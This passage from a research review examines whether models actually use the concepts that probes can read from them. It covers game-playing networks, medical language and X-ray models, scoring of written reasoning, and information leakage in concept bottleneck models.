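Failing a test of play is good evidence that a program lacks a concept only if failing hurts its chance of winning. The Hex program's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so there is no penalty for a wasted move in a game that is already won. In one such position, the program took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Pass rates for the other concepts also fell when Lovering and colleagues removed the threat of an immediate loss.

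Passing the tests can also be misleading, because in every forced position the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. A program that had learned only to interrupt such chains might pass many of the tests without a separate concept of a bridge or a crescent. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that results differed somewhat between concepts.

For a while during training, the whole program could also use concepts that the probes had barely begun to detect in the network. Its play in the test positions began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, because the search found the right replies by trying out moves. The network then learned to imitate the search.

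The opposite case, where a probe succeeds but the model fails a fair test, matters most for an inventory because it suggests that the model has the information and doesn't act on it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a clear example in Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied between settings by only about half a percentage point. Some of this stability is unsurprising, since the concepts are facts about the board, which doesn't change with the rating.

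Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which converts activations into moves, with a separate version for each concept. On new positions at ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A linear layer can't compute much about chess by itself, so most of the information behind those moves must already have been in the activations. Without retraining, strengthening features related to the concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

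Maia-2 is meant to play badly at low settings, but a network meant to play well can also fail to use a solution it has computed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, would choose if the network stopped there. In some puzzles, a middle layer had found the solution but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. Of these "forgotten" puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved.

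To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's concepts to describe the moves that each layer preferred. The late layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had missed before and miss 129 that it had solved. Someone who judged either network only by its moves would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't find the answer.

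### Do deep layers become "alien"?

In deep layers, probes also often detect human concepts less well. In AlphaZero, the scores for threats, material and material imbalance peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. In 2025, Lomasov and colleagues found a similar decline in the grandmaster-level chess model where they looked for knight outposts. The model has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and plays without search. They concluded that its early layers represent chess in human terms, while its deep layers, which produce the strong play, become "alien".

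The table gives the accuracy of their best probe for all six concepts, on standard chess and on their 240 shuffled (Chess960) positions.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
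| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15, not far above guessing. Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss on Chess960 as 10–20% and attribute it to memorised patterns. In percentage points, though, only four of the 18 combinations of concept and probe lost ten or more, and the largest loss was 11.7.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested the memorisation explanation through play. They trained their own model, which was the same size but a much weaker player. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, 99.36% of its moves were legal, and its rating on the website Lichess was about the same as in standard chess (1571 and 1550). Against weakened versions of Stockfish, it fell from third place out of six in standard chess to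 fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides on Lichess because people also depend on memorised openings, whereas Stockfish works out its moves by search. The model seems to play somewhat worse without familiar patterns, but it couldn't play this well from memorised positions alone.

The scores may decline across layers because the early ones overstate how well the model represents the concepts. The 270-million-parameter model receives a sequence of 79 tokens that describes the position and ends with a move, and two of the three kinds of probe read only the activation at the move. In layer 2, that activation has had little processing, but it should still identify the move. That alone could produce a good score, because the standard outpost positions all call for knight moves, and an a-pawn advance strongly suggests that the theme is advancing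 the a, b and c pawns. Consistent with this explanation, the four concepts tied to knights or pawns have the highest scores, while open lines and control of the centre, which involve several kinds of piece, have the lowest. If this is right, the decline may only mean that the model replaces the identity of the move with an estimate of how good it is. Training a probe on the move alone would test this.

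Even if the early layers do represent the concepts, probes could fail to find them in the deep layers because those layers may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The third kind of probe, a small neural network that read all 79 tokens, doesn't rule this out. It has a single weight for each token, so it can't look for one property on d5 and a different one on c7. It also did worse than logistic regression on knight outposts in standard chess (62.3% against 79.6%), although it could in principle have come close to the same solution by ignoring every token except the move. Its low scores probably reflect its training more than what the model contains.

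The information may also be in the activations for the board, which the two linear probes didn't cover. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a related chess model has features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved in the tactic. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to Leela's activations for all 64 squares, from earlier layers as well as the last one, and trained it to answer questions such as which pieces attack a given square. A language model is much more flexible than a linear probe, but it can work out some answers from the positions of the pieces, so its success doesn't show that Leela represents every fact in those answers.

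The explanation that best fits the other studies is that the network no longer needs some of the information. McGrath and colleagues suggest this for AlphaZero, though they also suggest that the information could instead be stored non-linearly. In Hex, concepts were clearest in the final layers when they could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when they would matter only later. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that in Leela's deeper layers, the information that affects a move gathers on the move's start and end squares. A general description of the position is of little use in a layer that is about to output a move. Researchers could test this explanation in the 270-million-parameter model by removing a concept's direction at an early layer and at a late one. If the concept is used and then discarded,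 only the early removal should change the move.

Deep layers also contain human concepts. In a layer near the end of Leela, Lin and colleagues found a feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give check. The feature was active on 75.2% of the squares that met a hand-written rule for such checks, and 64.5% of the squares where it was active met the rule. The shift towards safe play in Leela's late layers is also easy to describe in ordinary chess terms. But when McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations into factors without using any labels, they couldn't explain most of the factors in the later layers. Some of those factors may be alien to humans. Showing this would require finding a feature that changes the model's moves and that strong players can't understand even after studying examples. Grandmasters have already learned some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas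 by studying examples, so low scores on six listed concepts are far from enough to show that a model's concepts are alien.

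## Do medical models use the clinical concepts that can be read from them?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave II-Medical-8B, a language model tuned for medicine, notes on hospital patients and asked which of 17 broad disease chapters each patient's main diagnosis belonged to. The model gave the same answer for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, which is what guessing would achieve. Yet its activations separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model in the study, so someone who looked only at the activations would have thought it was good at the task.

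The mismatch is easy to spot here because the answers are wrong, but it is harder to spot when a model represents a clinical concept and reaches the right answer without using it. To detect that, researchers have to change the model's internal representation of the concept and see whether the answer changes.

### Erasing a concept and steering along it

One such test is erasure. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did it: they used a linear probe to find a feature's direction, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a direction *d* of length 1, the edited activation is

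*a*′ = *a* − ((*a* − μ)·*d*) *d*

where μ is the average activation. If μ is (1, 1) and *d* is (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). Every input now has the same value along *d*, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell inputs apart.

Damaging a model in almost any way can change its answers, so a drop in performance after erasing a feature isn't enough to show that the model uses it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which studies models of brain-wave recordings, counts a feature as used only if it meets four conditions. The feature must be readable from the model's activations. Erasing it must lower performance on test data, with a confidence interval for the drop that lies above zero. The result must remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. And the drop must be larger than the drop from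 a random erasure.

These rules are sensible for a concept inventory too, but erasing a random direction is a lenient comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually carries very little of what the model represents, so removing it does little harm. A stricter test would compare erasing the concept with erasing another that is equally easy to read from the model.

Erasure can also have no effect even though the model uses the concept. The same information may exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or later layers may recompute it from other words in the text.

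Steering adds the direction instead of removing it:

*a*′ = *a* + α*d*

where α sets the strength. If adding a "heart disease" direction makes the model more likely to answer "heart disease", the later layers respond to that direction. But the model may not have relied on the direction before anyone pushed on it. Steering shows what can change an answer, while erasure comes closer to showing what the answer depended on. Ideally a study would report both.

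### Seventeen chapters in 8,617 notes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used steering in the broadest study so far of clinical concepts inside language models. They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American hospital records, with at most 1,000 for each chapter of diagnosis codes. Each summary had several codes, but they kept only the main one, because the others are often copied from earlier visits or added for billing. They used half of the summaries to build the steering directions and choose the settings, and the other half to test them. They ran the largest models on a subset of 4,334 summaries.

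Five of the eleven models were Qwen models and six were Gemma models, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a layer's activations over all the words in each note, then built the chapter directions from sparse autoencoder features as described earlier. They call these directions "clinical concept centers".

The AUCs given earlier show that the chapters were easy to read from the models, and the best single feature did almost as well at nearly every depth. To check that the features responded to more than disease names, the researchers tested the ten best features for each chapter on other text. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten. Full notes from a neighbouring chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6, and sentences about sport or food activated almost none.

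But the notes still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, where the doctor records what the patient had. A model could place a note in the right chapter by reading the diagnosis and knowing that a heart attack is a heart disease. The test with bare diagnoses is some evidence against this, but a three-word label differs from a long note in many ways. Repeating the analysis with the section deleted would be more convincing.

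The printed list of chapters also contains errors. In ICD-9, the version of the catalogue used here, codes 390–459 are circulatory diseases. The paper's prompt assigns them to the sense organs, gives the wrong codes for each of the remaining ten chapters, and omits injuries. The wrong codes may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if the models saw the prompt as printed, the names and codes did not match for 11 of the 17 options. The chapter counts add up to 9,217, not 8,617.

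### What happened when they steered

For the main steering test, a model read a note and chose a chapter by letter, from A to Q. The researchers added the direction for the note's true chapter at the last word of the prompt and measured the probability of the correct letter. They tried every layer and several strengths, and picked the best combination using the first half of the notes. Four controls addressed other explanations for any gain:

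- They shuffled the chapter labels among the notes and rebuilt the directions. If these meaningless directions also helped, the gain would come from the procedure.
- They added the direction of a wrong chapter. If that helped too, any push towards medical content would do.
- They added random directions of the same length, which measures the effect of disturbing the model at all.
- They added the output-word direction, which directly raises the probability of the correct letter. If the chapter direction were a disguised version of this, it would have nothing to do with medicine.

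The table gives the results on the second half of the notes, in percentage points.

| Model | Correct-letter probability before | Change | 95% interval | Change minus effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.85 | 6.52 to 7.19 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 46.5% | +5.15 | 4.75 to 5.55 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.92 | 6.45 to 7.39 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.06 | 3.64 to 4.47 | +5.7 |
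| II-Medical-8B (Qwen family) | 11.1% | +7.80 | 6.95 to 8.67 | +6.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.58 | 0.53 to 0.62 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.54 | 1.15 to 1.94 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.15 | −0.05 to 0.36 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.14 | −0.05 to 0.36 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.93 | 1.54 to 2.31 | +2.5 |

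The effects in the Qwen family are clear. The output-word direction did not reproduce them, and in Qwen3-8B-Base it was almost at right angles to the chapter directions (a cosine of 0.003). Subtracting the chapter direction lowered the probability of the correct letter, as expected. The paper gives no figures for the shuffled labels, or for the wrong chapters in this task.

The Gemma results are much weaker. For two models the interval includes zero, and in MedGemma-4B-it the chapter direction did no better than random ones. The last column can also overstate the effect of the chapter direction. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, that direction changed the probability by only 0.15, so almost all of the 3.3 points come from the harm that random directions did.

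Vaidyanathan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models in both families use the concept centers. That conclusion is too strong for the Gemma models, although the test may have pushed them too weakly. All six did best at a strength of 100, the highest tested. A push of that strength is about 15% of the typical distance between chapters in one Gemma model (about 667), but more than five times that distance in Qwen3-8B-Base (18).

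The effect of a push depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the weakest and strongest push was 28.3 percentage points at some layers and 2.2 at others, although the chapters were about equally readable at both. The effect also depended on the direction used. In the same model, the ordinary difference of means never raised the probability by more than 0.3 points, while the version that passed through the autoencoder raised it by up to 3.8. A team that tested only the ordinary version could have concluded that the model does not use the concept.

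My main reservation is that the concept being tested is the same as the answer. The researchers add "circulatory disease" and the model becomes more likely to answer "circulatory disease". The output-word control rules out a direction for the letter H, but a direction meaning "my answer is the circulatory chapter" would pass all four controls. Because the study didn't erase these directions, it also can't show that the model needed them to classify the notes.

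### Free text and two raters

In a harder test, the researchers let three models write their own diagnoses while steering them at every word. Over 1,624 notes per model, steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Qwen3-8B-Base changed 74 of its diagnoses, for a net gain of 18 correct ones. The result for the one Gemma model tested could be chance (*p* = 0.08), but the combined result for all three models is unlikely to be. In each model, steering with the true chapter's direction worked best, followed by a random direction and then a wrong chapter's direction.

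However, the researchers had to know the true chapter to choose the direction. They argue that a hospital often knows something similar, such as which department is asking. The department is a weaker clue than the true diagnosis, and a hospital could put it in the prompt instead. When the researchers told the models to act as the matching specialist, accuracy on the multiple-choice task rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

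They also tested whether the activations predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones and joints with no assigned role, as the matching specialist, and as a specialist in another field. For each pair of answers, the researchers predicted that raters would prefer the one with more "musculoskeletal" activation relative to the other chapters. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student then compared the answers in 38 cases without knowing which was which.

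Leaving out ties, the prediction was right in 56% of the 194 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. It was right in 66% of the half with the largest gaps in activation and in 76% of the top quarter (38 of 50). This implies that it was right in 45% of the half with the smallest gaps. The predictions were fixed in advance, but the planned analysis doesn't mention splitting the pairs by gap. The 50 comparisons in the top quarter also aren't independent, because both raters judged the same answers.

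The assigned roles are a simpler explanation. Raters preferred the answer written with no role to the one written as the wrong specialist by 50 to 20, and in their comments they complained of invented credentials and irrelevant blood diseases. Those pairs also had the largest typical gaps in activation. A rule chosen in hindsight, which ranks no role first, the right specialist second and the wrong specialist last, would have agreed with 127 of the 194 judgements (65%), while the activations agreed with 108 (56%).

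### Are these the concepts clinicians reason with?

Doctors mostly don't make diagnoses using categories like "circulatory disease". A doctor who suspects heart failure looks for swollen legs, crackles in the lungs and raised pressure in the neck veins. The diagnosis is filed under "circulatory disease" afterwards, along with strokes and varicose veins. The catalogue's categories also don't match how medical practice is divided. For the test with the two raters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues had to leave out questions about fractures and gout because the catalogue puts them under injuries and metabolic disease, even though fractures are a normal part of an orthopaedic surgeon's work.

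They chose chapters because the individual codes are extremely fine-grained, and they doubted that a model would represent each one separately. Chapters also roughly match hospital departments, so the result may be useful for checking which specialty a model is drawing on. But a test of clinical reasoning needs a concept that is evidence for the answer. For example, a researcher could remove "raised neck veins" from the activations and see whether the model still diagnoses heart failure.

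### Findings on X-rays

Radiology comes closer to this because its concepts are findings. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a model from Harrison.ai that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports. They computed difference-of-means directions for 17 chest findings and 24 bone and joint findings. On held-out images, the directions had a mean AUC of 0.873 for the chest and 0.895 for bones and joints. The direction for joint space narrowing, the main sign of a worn knee, had an AUC of 0.914.

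Devices were among the easiest chest concepts to read. The AUC was 0.965 for a breathing tube and 0.956 for a pacemaker, compared with 0.797 for a collapsed lung and 0.776 for fluid around the lungs. Mall and colleagues also compared the directions with each other and concluded that the model groups findings as a radiologist would. For example, the directions for a breathing tube and a central venous catheter have a cosine similarity of 0.75. But very sick patients often have both, so the directions could be similar just because the same images contributed to each.

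They then steered the model on images without the finding and measured the change in the score for the first part of the finding's name. For 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 others, adding the direction raised the score and subtracting the direction lowered it. The report says that the model "both reads the direction and writes to it" in these cases, and that the other directions are still dependable for detecting and suppressing a finding.

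The steering results don't support that second conclusion. For 21 of the 22 remaining findings, the score fell whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction at the basic strength. For ankylosis (a fused joint), it fell by 9.9 when they subtracted the direction and by 9.7 when they added it. At this strength, the added or subtracted vector is as long as a typical activation, so it may have disrupted the model. Results for random directions would show how much disruption to expect, but the report gives none.

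Readability was again a poor guide to whether a concept passed the two-way test. A loose fragment in a joint had an AUC of 0.999 but failed, while a plain fracture had an AUC of 0.800 and passed. Joint space narrowing also passed, which suggests that its direction affects whether the model mentions narrowing. The report doesn't test the more interesting question of whether pushing towards narrowing also makes the model diagnose osteoarthritis. That experiment would need care because the directions for narrowing and osteoarthritis have a cosine of 0.82, so a push along one is also a large push along the other.

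Researchers can also test dependence by erasing the finding from the image itself, which works even for commercial models whose activations are secret. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports this test on nine models. With the lesion present, all nine answered correctly on 83% to 89% of images. After the researchers erased the lesion from 219 images, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of them. The models also reported a lesion in 9% to 31% of unedited images that had none.

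The question's wording alone doesn't explain this, since none of the models reported a lesion when shown a blank grey image. Something else in the pictures must have prompted the answer, perhaps a shortcut, a real sign of disease outside the erased area, or a trace of the editing. The useful result for an inventory is that models within six points of each other on the original images differed by about 20 points once the lesion was erased.

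### When the information is there but steering doesn't help

If a model represents something but fails to act on it, steering might correct the mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested this on triage, where the model has to recognise dangerous cases. The models' activations distinguished hazards with near-perfect accuracy, more than 50 percentage points better than their answers. Of four methods for closing this gap, only steering along a "truthfulness" direction fixed more errors than it caused, but it needed a high strength and fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. In Steerling-8B, the model trained with a machine-made list of 33,732 concepts, steering along hazard concepts did no better than steering along random ones.

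*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined a type of failure instead of a clinical concept. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times. When at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", meaning that the model could usually answer the question but its reasoning had led it to a wrong answer. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the more common type, and it detected just 34% of the overthinking cases.

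Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the settings where Liu examined the full text, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but corrections never reliably outnumbered new mistakes. The same software could steer the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

Erasure had a clearer effect. Removing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers but introduced 177 new errors, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. By the usual standard, this is evidence that the model uses the direction. But if the direction represented only a tendency to overthink, removing it should have helped. Liu suggests that it overlaps with directions the model needs for answering medical questions, and acknowledges that it may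 itself be part of correct reasoning. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, so a significant erasure result doesn't confirm that a direction represents the concept it's named after.

The 71.6% came from activations at the end of a finished answer. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe got 54.4%, where guessing gets 50%. A signal that appears while the model is making its mistake may come too late to prevent it, but it can still be a warning. A related probe, trained to recognise wrong answers, let the model decline the 40% of questions where its answers looked least reliable, which raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

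These negative results apply only to particular ways of steering. In Liu's study, a small network that learned a different correction for each activation gained 2.8 points. Both studies also tested whether steering makes a model more accurate, which is harder to show than that the model responds to a concept at all.

### Reading the same thing in different text

All these tests depend on the direction meaning the same thing in new cases. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) examined this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using probes that read whether a medical answer is correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an internet post. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models and then changed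 one thing at a time.

| What changed | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Exam questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The AUC started at 0.775, so a fall of 0.21 leaves it only slightly above chance. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of the original exam made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how that exam's wrong answers were written, but they reached this explanation by ruling out others.

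The small effect of specialty suggests that a direction found in cardiology questions reflects more than cardiology vocabulary. The effect of style is worrying for hospital use, because clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. Including all four styles in the training data recovered an average of 0.061 AUC. Asking the model whether the answer was correct, and reading the probability it gave to "yes", worked about as well as the probe on the two larger models.

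Correctness isn't a clinical concept, so these numbers may not carry over to "pneumonia" or "narrowed joint space". Vaidyanathan and colleagues did test their chapter directions on text from patients' questions, without recomputing them. In the five Qwen-family models, AUCs ranged from 0.630 to 0.815. Measured as AUC above chance (0.5), the directions kept 45% to 86% of the separation they had in hospital notes. A team should therefore repeat the probe and the intervention on the kind of text its model will receive.

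### Scoring the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, and this text can be checked against an expert's list of concepts without examining the activations. Suppose an expert lists five things that matter in a case of suspected lung clot: recent surgery, sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse, low oxygen and a swollen calf. If the model's reasoning mentions six concepts, four of which are on the list, its precision is 4/6, or 0.67, and its recall is 4/5, or 0.80.

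*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to problems from recent papers in theoretical science. Doctoral students listed the concepts needed for each problem. One language model then extracted the concepts from another model's reasoning, matched them to the list and counted the hits, misses and extras. Five models had to find the concepts in a set of papers, some of them irrelevant. Their recall was 0.22 to 0.33, yet they solved 40% to 57% of the problems. They may have solved some problems in other ways or used concepts that they didn't write down, or the matching may have been too strict.

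When the researchers gave the models the list of concepts, recall rose to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the models solved 70% to 81% of the problems. In some of the remaining failures, a model restated the right concept but then fell back on a plausible-sounding generic method instead of applying it. These failures matter for a concept inventory because a score that counts mentions gives them full credit. In the lung clot example, a model could list the swollen calf but still reach the same diagnosis if the calf were normal.

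A model may also be able to define a concept without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but sometimes failed when they had to recognise examples, produce their own or edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

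The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a good exam needs only a small set of questions to rule them all out. Anyone who answers every question correctly must have understood the concept. But a language model might misunderstand it in ways that no person does, so it could answer every question correctly and still apply the concept wrongly elsewhere.

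After the models defined a concept correctly, their failure rate was 0.40 for producing examples, 0.40 for editing them and 0.55 for recognising them. The paper doubles the error rate for recognition so that guessing scores 1, which means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. It has no human comparison group for these tasks, only a judgement that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That judgement is convincing for rhymes, but less so for spotting psychological biases in internet forum posts, where people who can define a bias may well miss it.

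These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these errors, but the point about exams still applies to any model whose mistakes differ from ours. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried crediting a model with a concept only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept. This made it only slightly more likely that the model would get ten further questions right. A medical team would need many cases for each concept, including near misses and pairs in which only the relevant finding changes, like the paired causal questions described earlier.

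## When does a concept score carry information about something else?

A model's written reasoning can mention a concept that its answer doesn't depend on. A concept bottleneck model is meant to prevent this by computing its answer from the experts' concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which supplied the list of ten knee findings, set out the design that later work builds on.

The model works in two stages. A neural network called the concept encoder turns the X-ray into one score for each finding, usually between 0 and 1. A much simpler part, the head, receives only these scores and computes the grade from them. Suppose the head's rule is

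grade = 0.5 + 2 × narrowing + osteophytes

and the encoder gives a knee 0.2 for narrowing and 0.8 for osteophytes. The grade is 1.7. A radiologist who sees that the joint space is clearly narrowed can change the 0.2 to 1 and watch the grade rise to 3.3.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) simulated such corrections on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, starting with the concepts each model was least sure of. Five corrections raised a standard model's accuracy from 67% to 77%. Park's own model also updates related concepts, so a correction confirming a black crown raises its estimate that the throat is black. Five corrections raised its accuracy from 72% to 97%. Corrections are unusually informative in this dataset because every bird of a species has the same concept labels.

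The score for narrowing often carries information about other things too, although the discussion so far assumes that it reflects only narrowing. Researchers call this extra information "leakage" and first studied it in these models.

### How other information gets in

There are three ways to train a concept bottleneck model, and they differ in how easily they let other information into the scores.

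- In independent training, the encoder learns to match the experts' concept labels, and the head learns to compute the answer from those same labels. The two parts meet only once both are finished.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's scores.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising λ × (concept error) + (answer error). The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network.

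Joint training rewards the encoder for adding extra information to its scores when that helps the head predict the grade. For example, scores of 0.88 and 0.93 both mean "present", but training will favour 0.93 if it helps the head get the grade right. Sequential training doesn't reward the encoder for this, but the head can still learn to use any extra information in the scores. Independent training is the safest, especially when the model also rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Researchers call a model with rounded scores "hard" and one that passes on probabilities "soft".

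*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each concept's part of the model to predict that concept but doesn't limit what else that part may encode. In the worst case, that part could encode the entire image.

A concept list that is too short can have serious consequences. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. Training could cause the aggressiveness score to carry some information about spread. A doctor who then corrects that score would unknowingly change the information about spread that the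 head receives.

### Two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, the score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. The comparison with the true concept is essential because knees with joint space narrowing often have osteophytes too, so even a perfect score for narrowing will carry some information about osteophytes and about the grade.

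Their measure uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H* of the answer is how uncertain it is, and a balanced yes/no answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information *I* between two things is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. For each concept, the leakage about the answer is

*I*(score; answer)/*H*(answer) − *I*(true concept; answer)/*H*(answer)

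or zero if this is negative. It runs from 0 to 1. The measure for a pair of concepts has the same form. It takes the information that the two scores share, subtracts what the two true concepts share, and scales each part by the entropies of the pair.

A score can be perfect for its concept and still leak. For example, suppose that a concept is unrelated to a balanced yes/no answer, and that the four kinds of case in the table are equally common.

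| Concept | Answer | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| Present | No | 0.6 | 1 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absent | No | 0.1 | 0 |

Thresholding the score at 0.5 identifies the concept correctly every time, and the score's AUC is 1. The true concept is independent of the answer, so *I*(true concept; answer) is 0. But each of the four scores occurs with only one answer, so *I*(score; answer) is 1 bit. The leakage is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the maximum. Rounding the scores reduces the leakage to 0, because a rounded score of 1 is equally common with either answer.

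Now suppose the head has learned to answer "yes" to 0.9 and 0.4 and "no" to 0.6 and 0.1, and is always right. An expert goes through the cases and confirms that the model identified every concept correctly. The software then has to turn each "present" or "absent" into a number. According to Almudévar and colleagues, the usual practice is to take the 95th percentile of the scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent", which here are 0.9 and 0.1. The head now answers "yes" whenever the concept is present and "no" whenever it is absent. The expert's confirmation has therefore reduced the head's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

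The measure shows what information a score makes available, which may be more than the head uses. A head with a single cut-off could get at most three of the four kinds of case right.

The subtraction can also hide leakage. A score that measures its own concept poorly loses some legitimate information about the answer, and an equal amount of leaked information would cancel that loss. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring how much information the scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known, written *I*(answer; scores | true concepts). This measure takes all the scores together, so it can also detect information spread over several of them.

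This measure of leakage is harder to estimate because it requires two predictors of the answer, one given only the true concepts and one given both the concepts and the scores. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell. But they depended on the type of predictor, and a few were negative, which is impossible for an amount of information.

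Both measures also depend on how detailed the labels are. If radiologists recorded only whether a joint was narrowed, a score that reflects how narrow the joint is will predict the grade better than their label does. Both measures would count this improvement as leakage, even though it comes from information about the concept.

### Tests on trained models

Very poor concept scores can be a warning sign. In the experiment by Debole and colleagues described earlier, models predicted gender well from concept scores that were worse than chance. But good scores aren't reassuring either. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on the concepts and the answer, then replaced all the scores with the true concepts. In one pair, trained on pictures of coloured shapes, both models had predicted the concepts and the answer with 100% accuracy. With the true concepts,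 one model's accuracy on the answer stayed at 100% and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in the weight on the concepts, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. In two other pairs, the leakier model's accuracy was 30 and 14 points below what the true concepts allow.

A fall like this is strong evidence of leakage, but a model can leak without showing one. The normalised measure correlated fairly well with these shortfalls across eight datasets (0.49 to 0.84). An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores, did worse on all eight. For skin lesions, its correlation was −0.06, compared with 0.49 for the normalised measure.

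Parisini and colleagues also looked for causes of leakage. Removing relevant concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true rule wasn't linear, using a linear head increased it in 7 of 9, since the encoder then has to make up for what the head can't compute. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage, but only up to a point.

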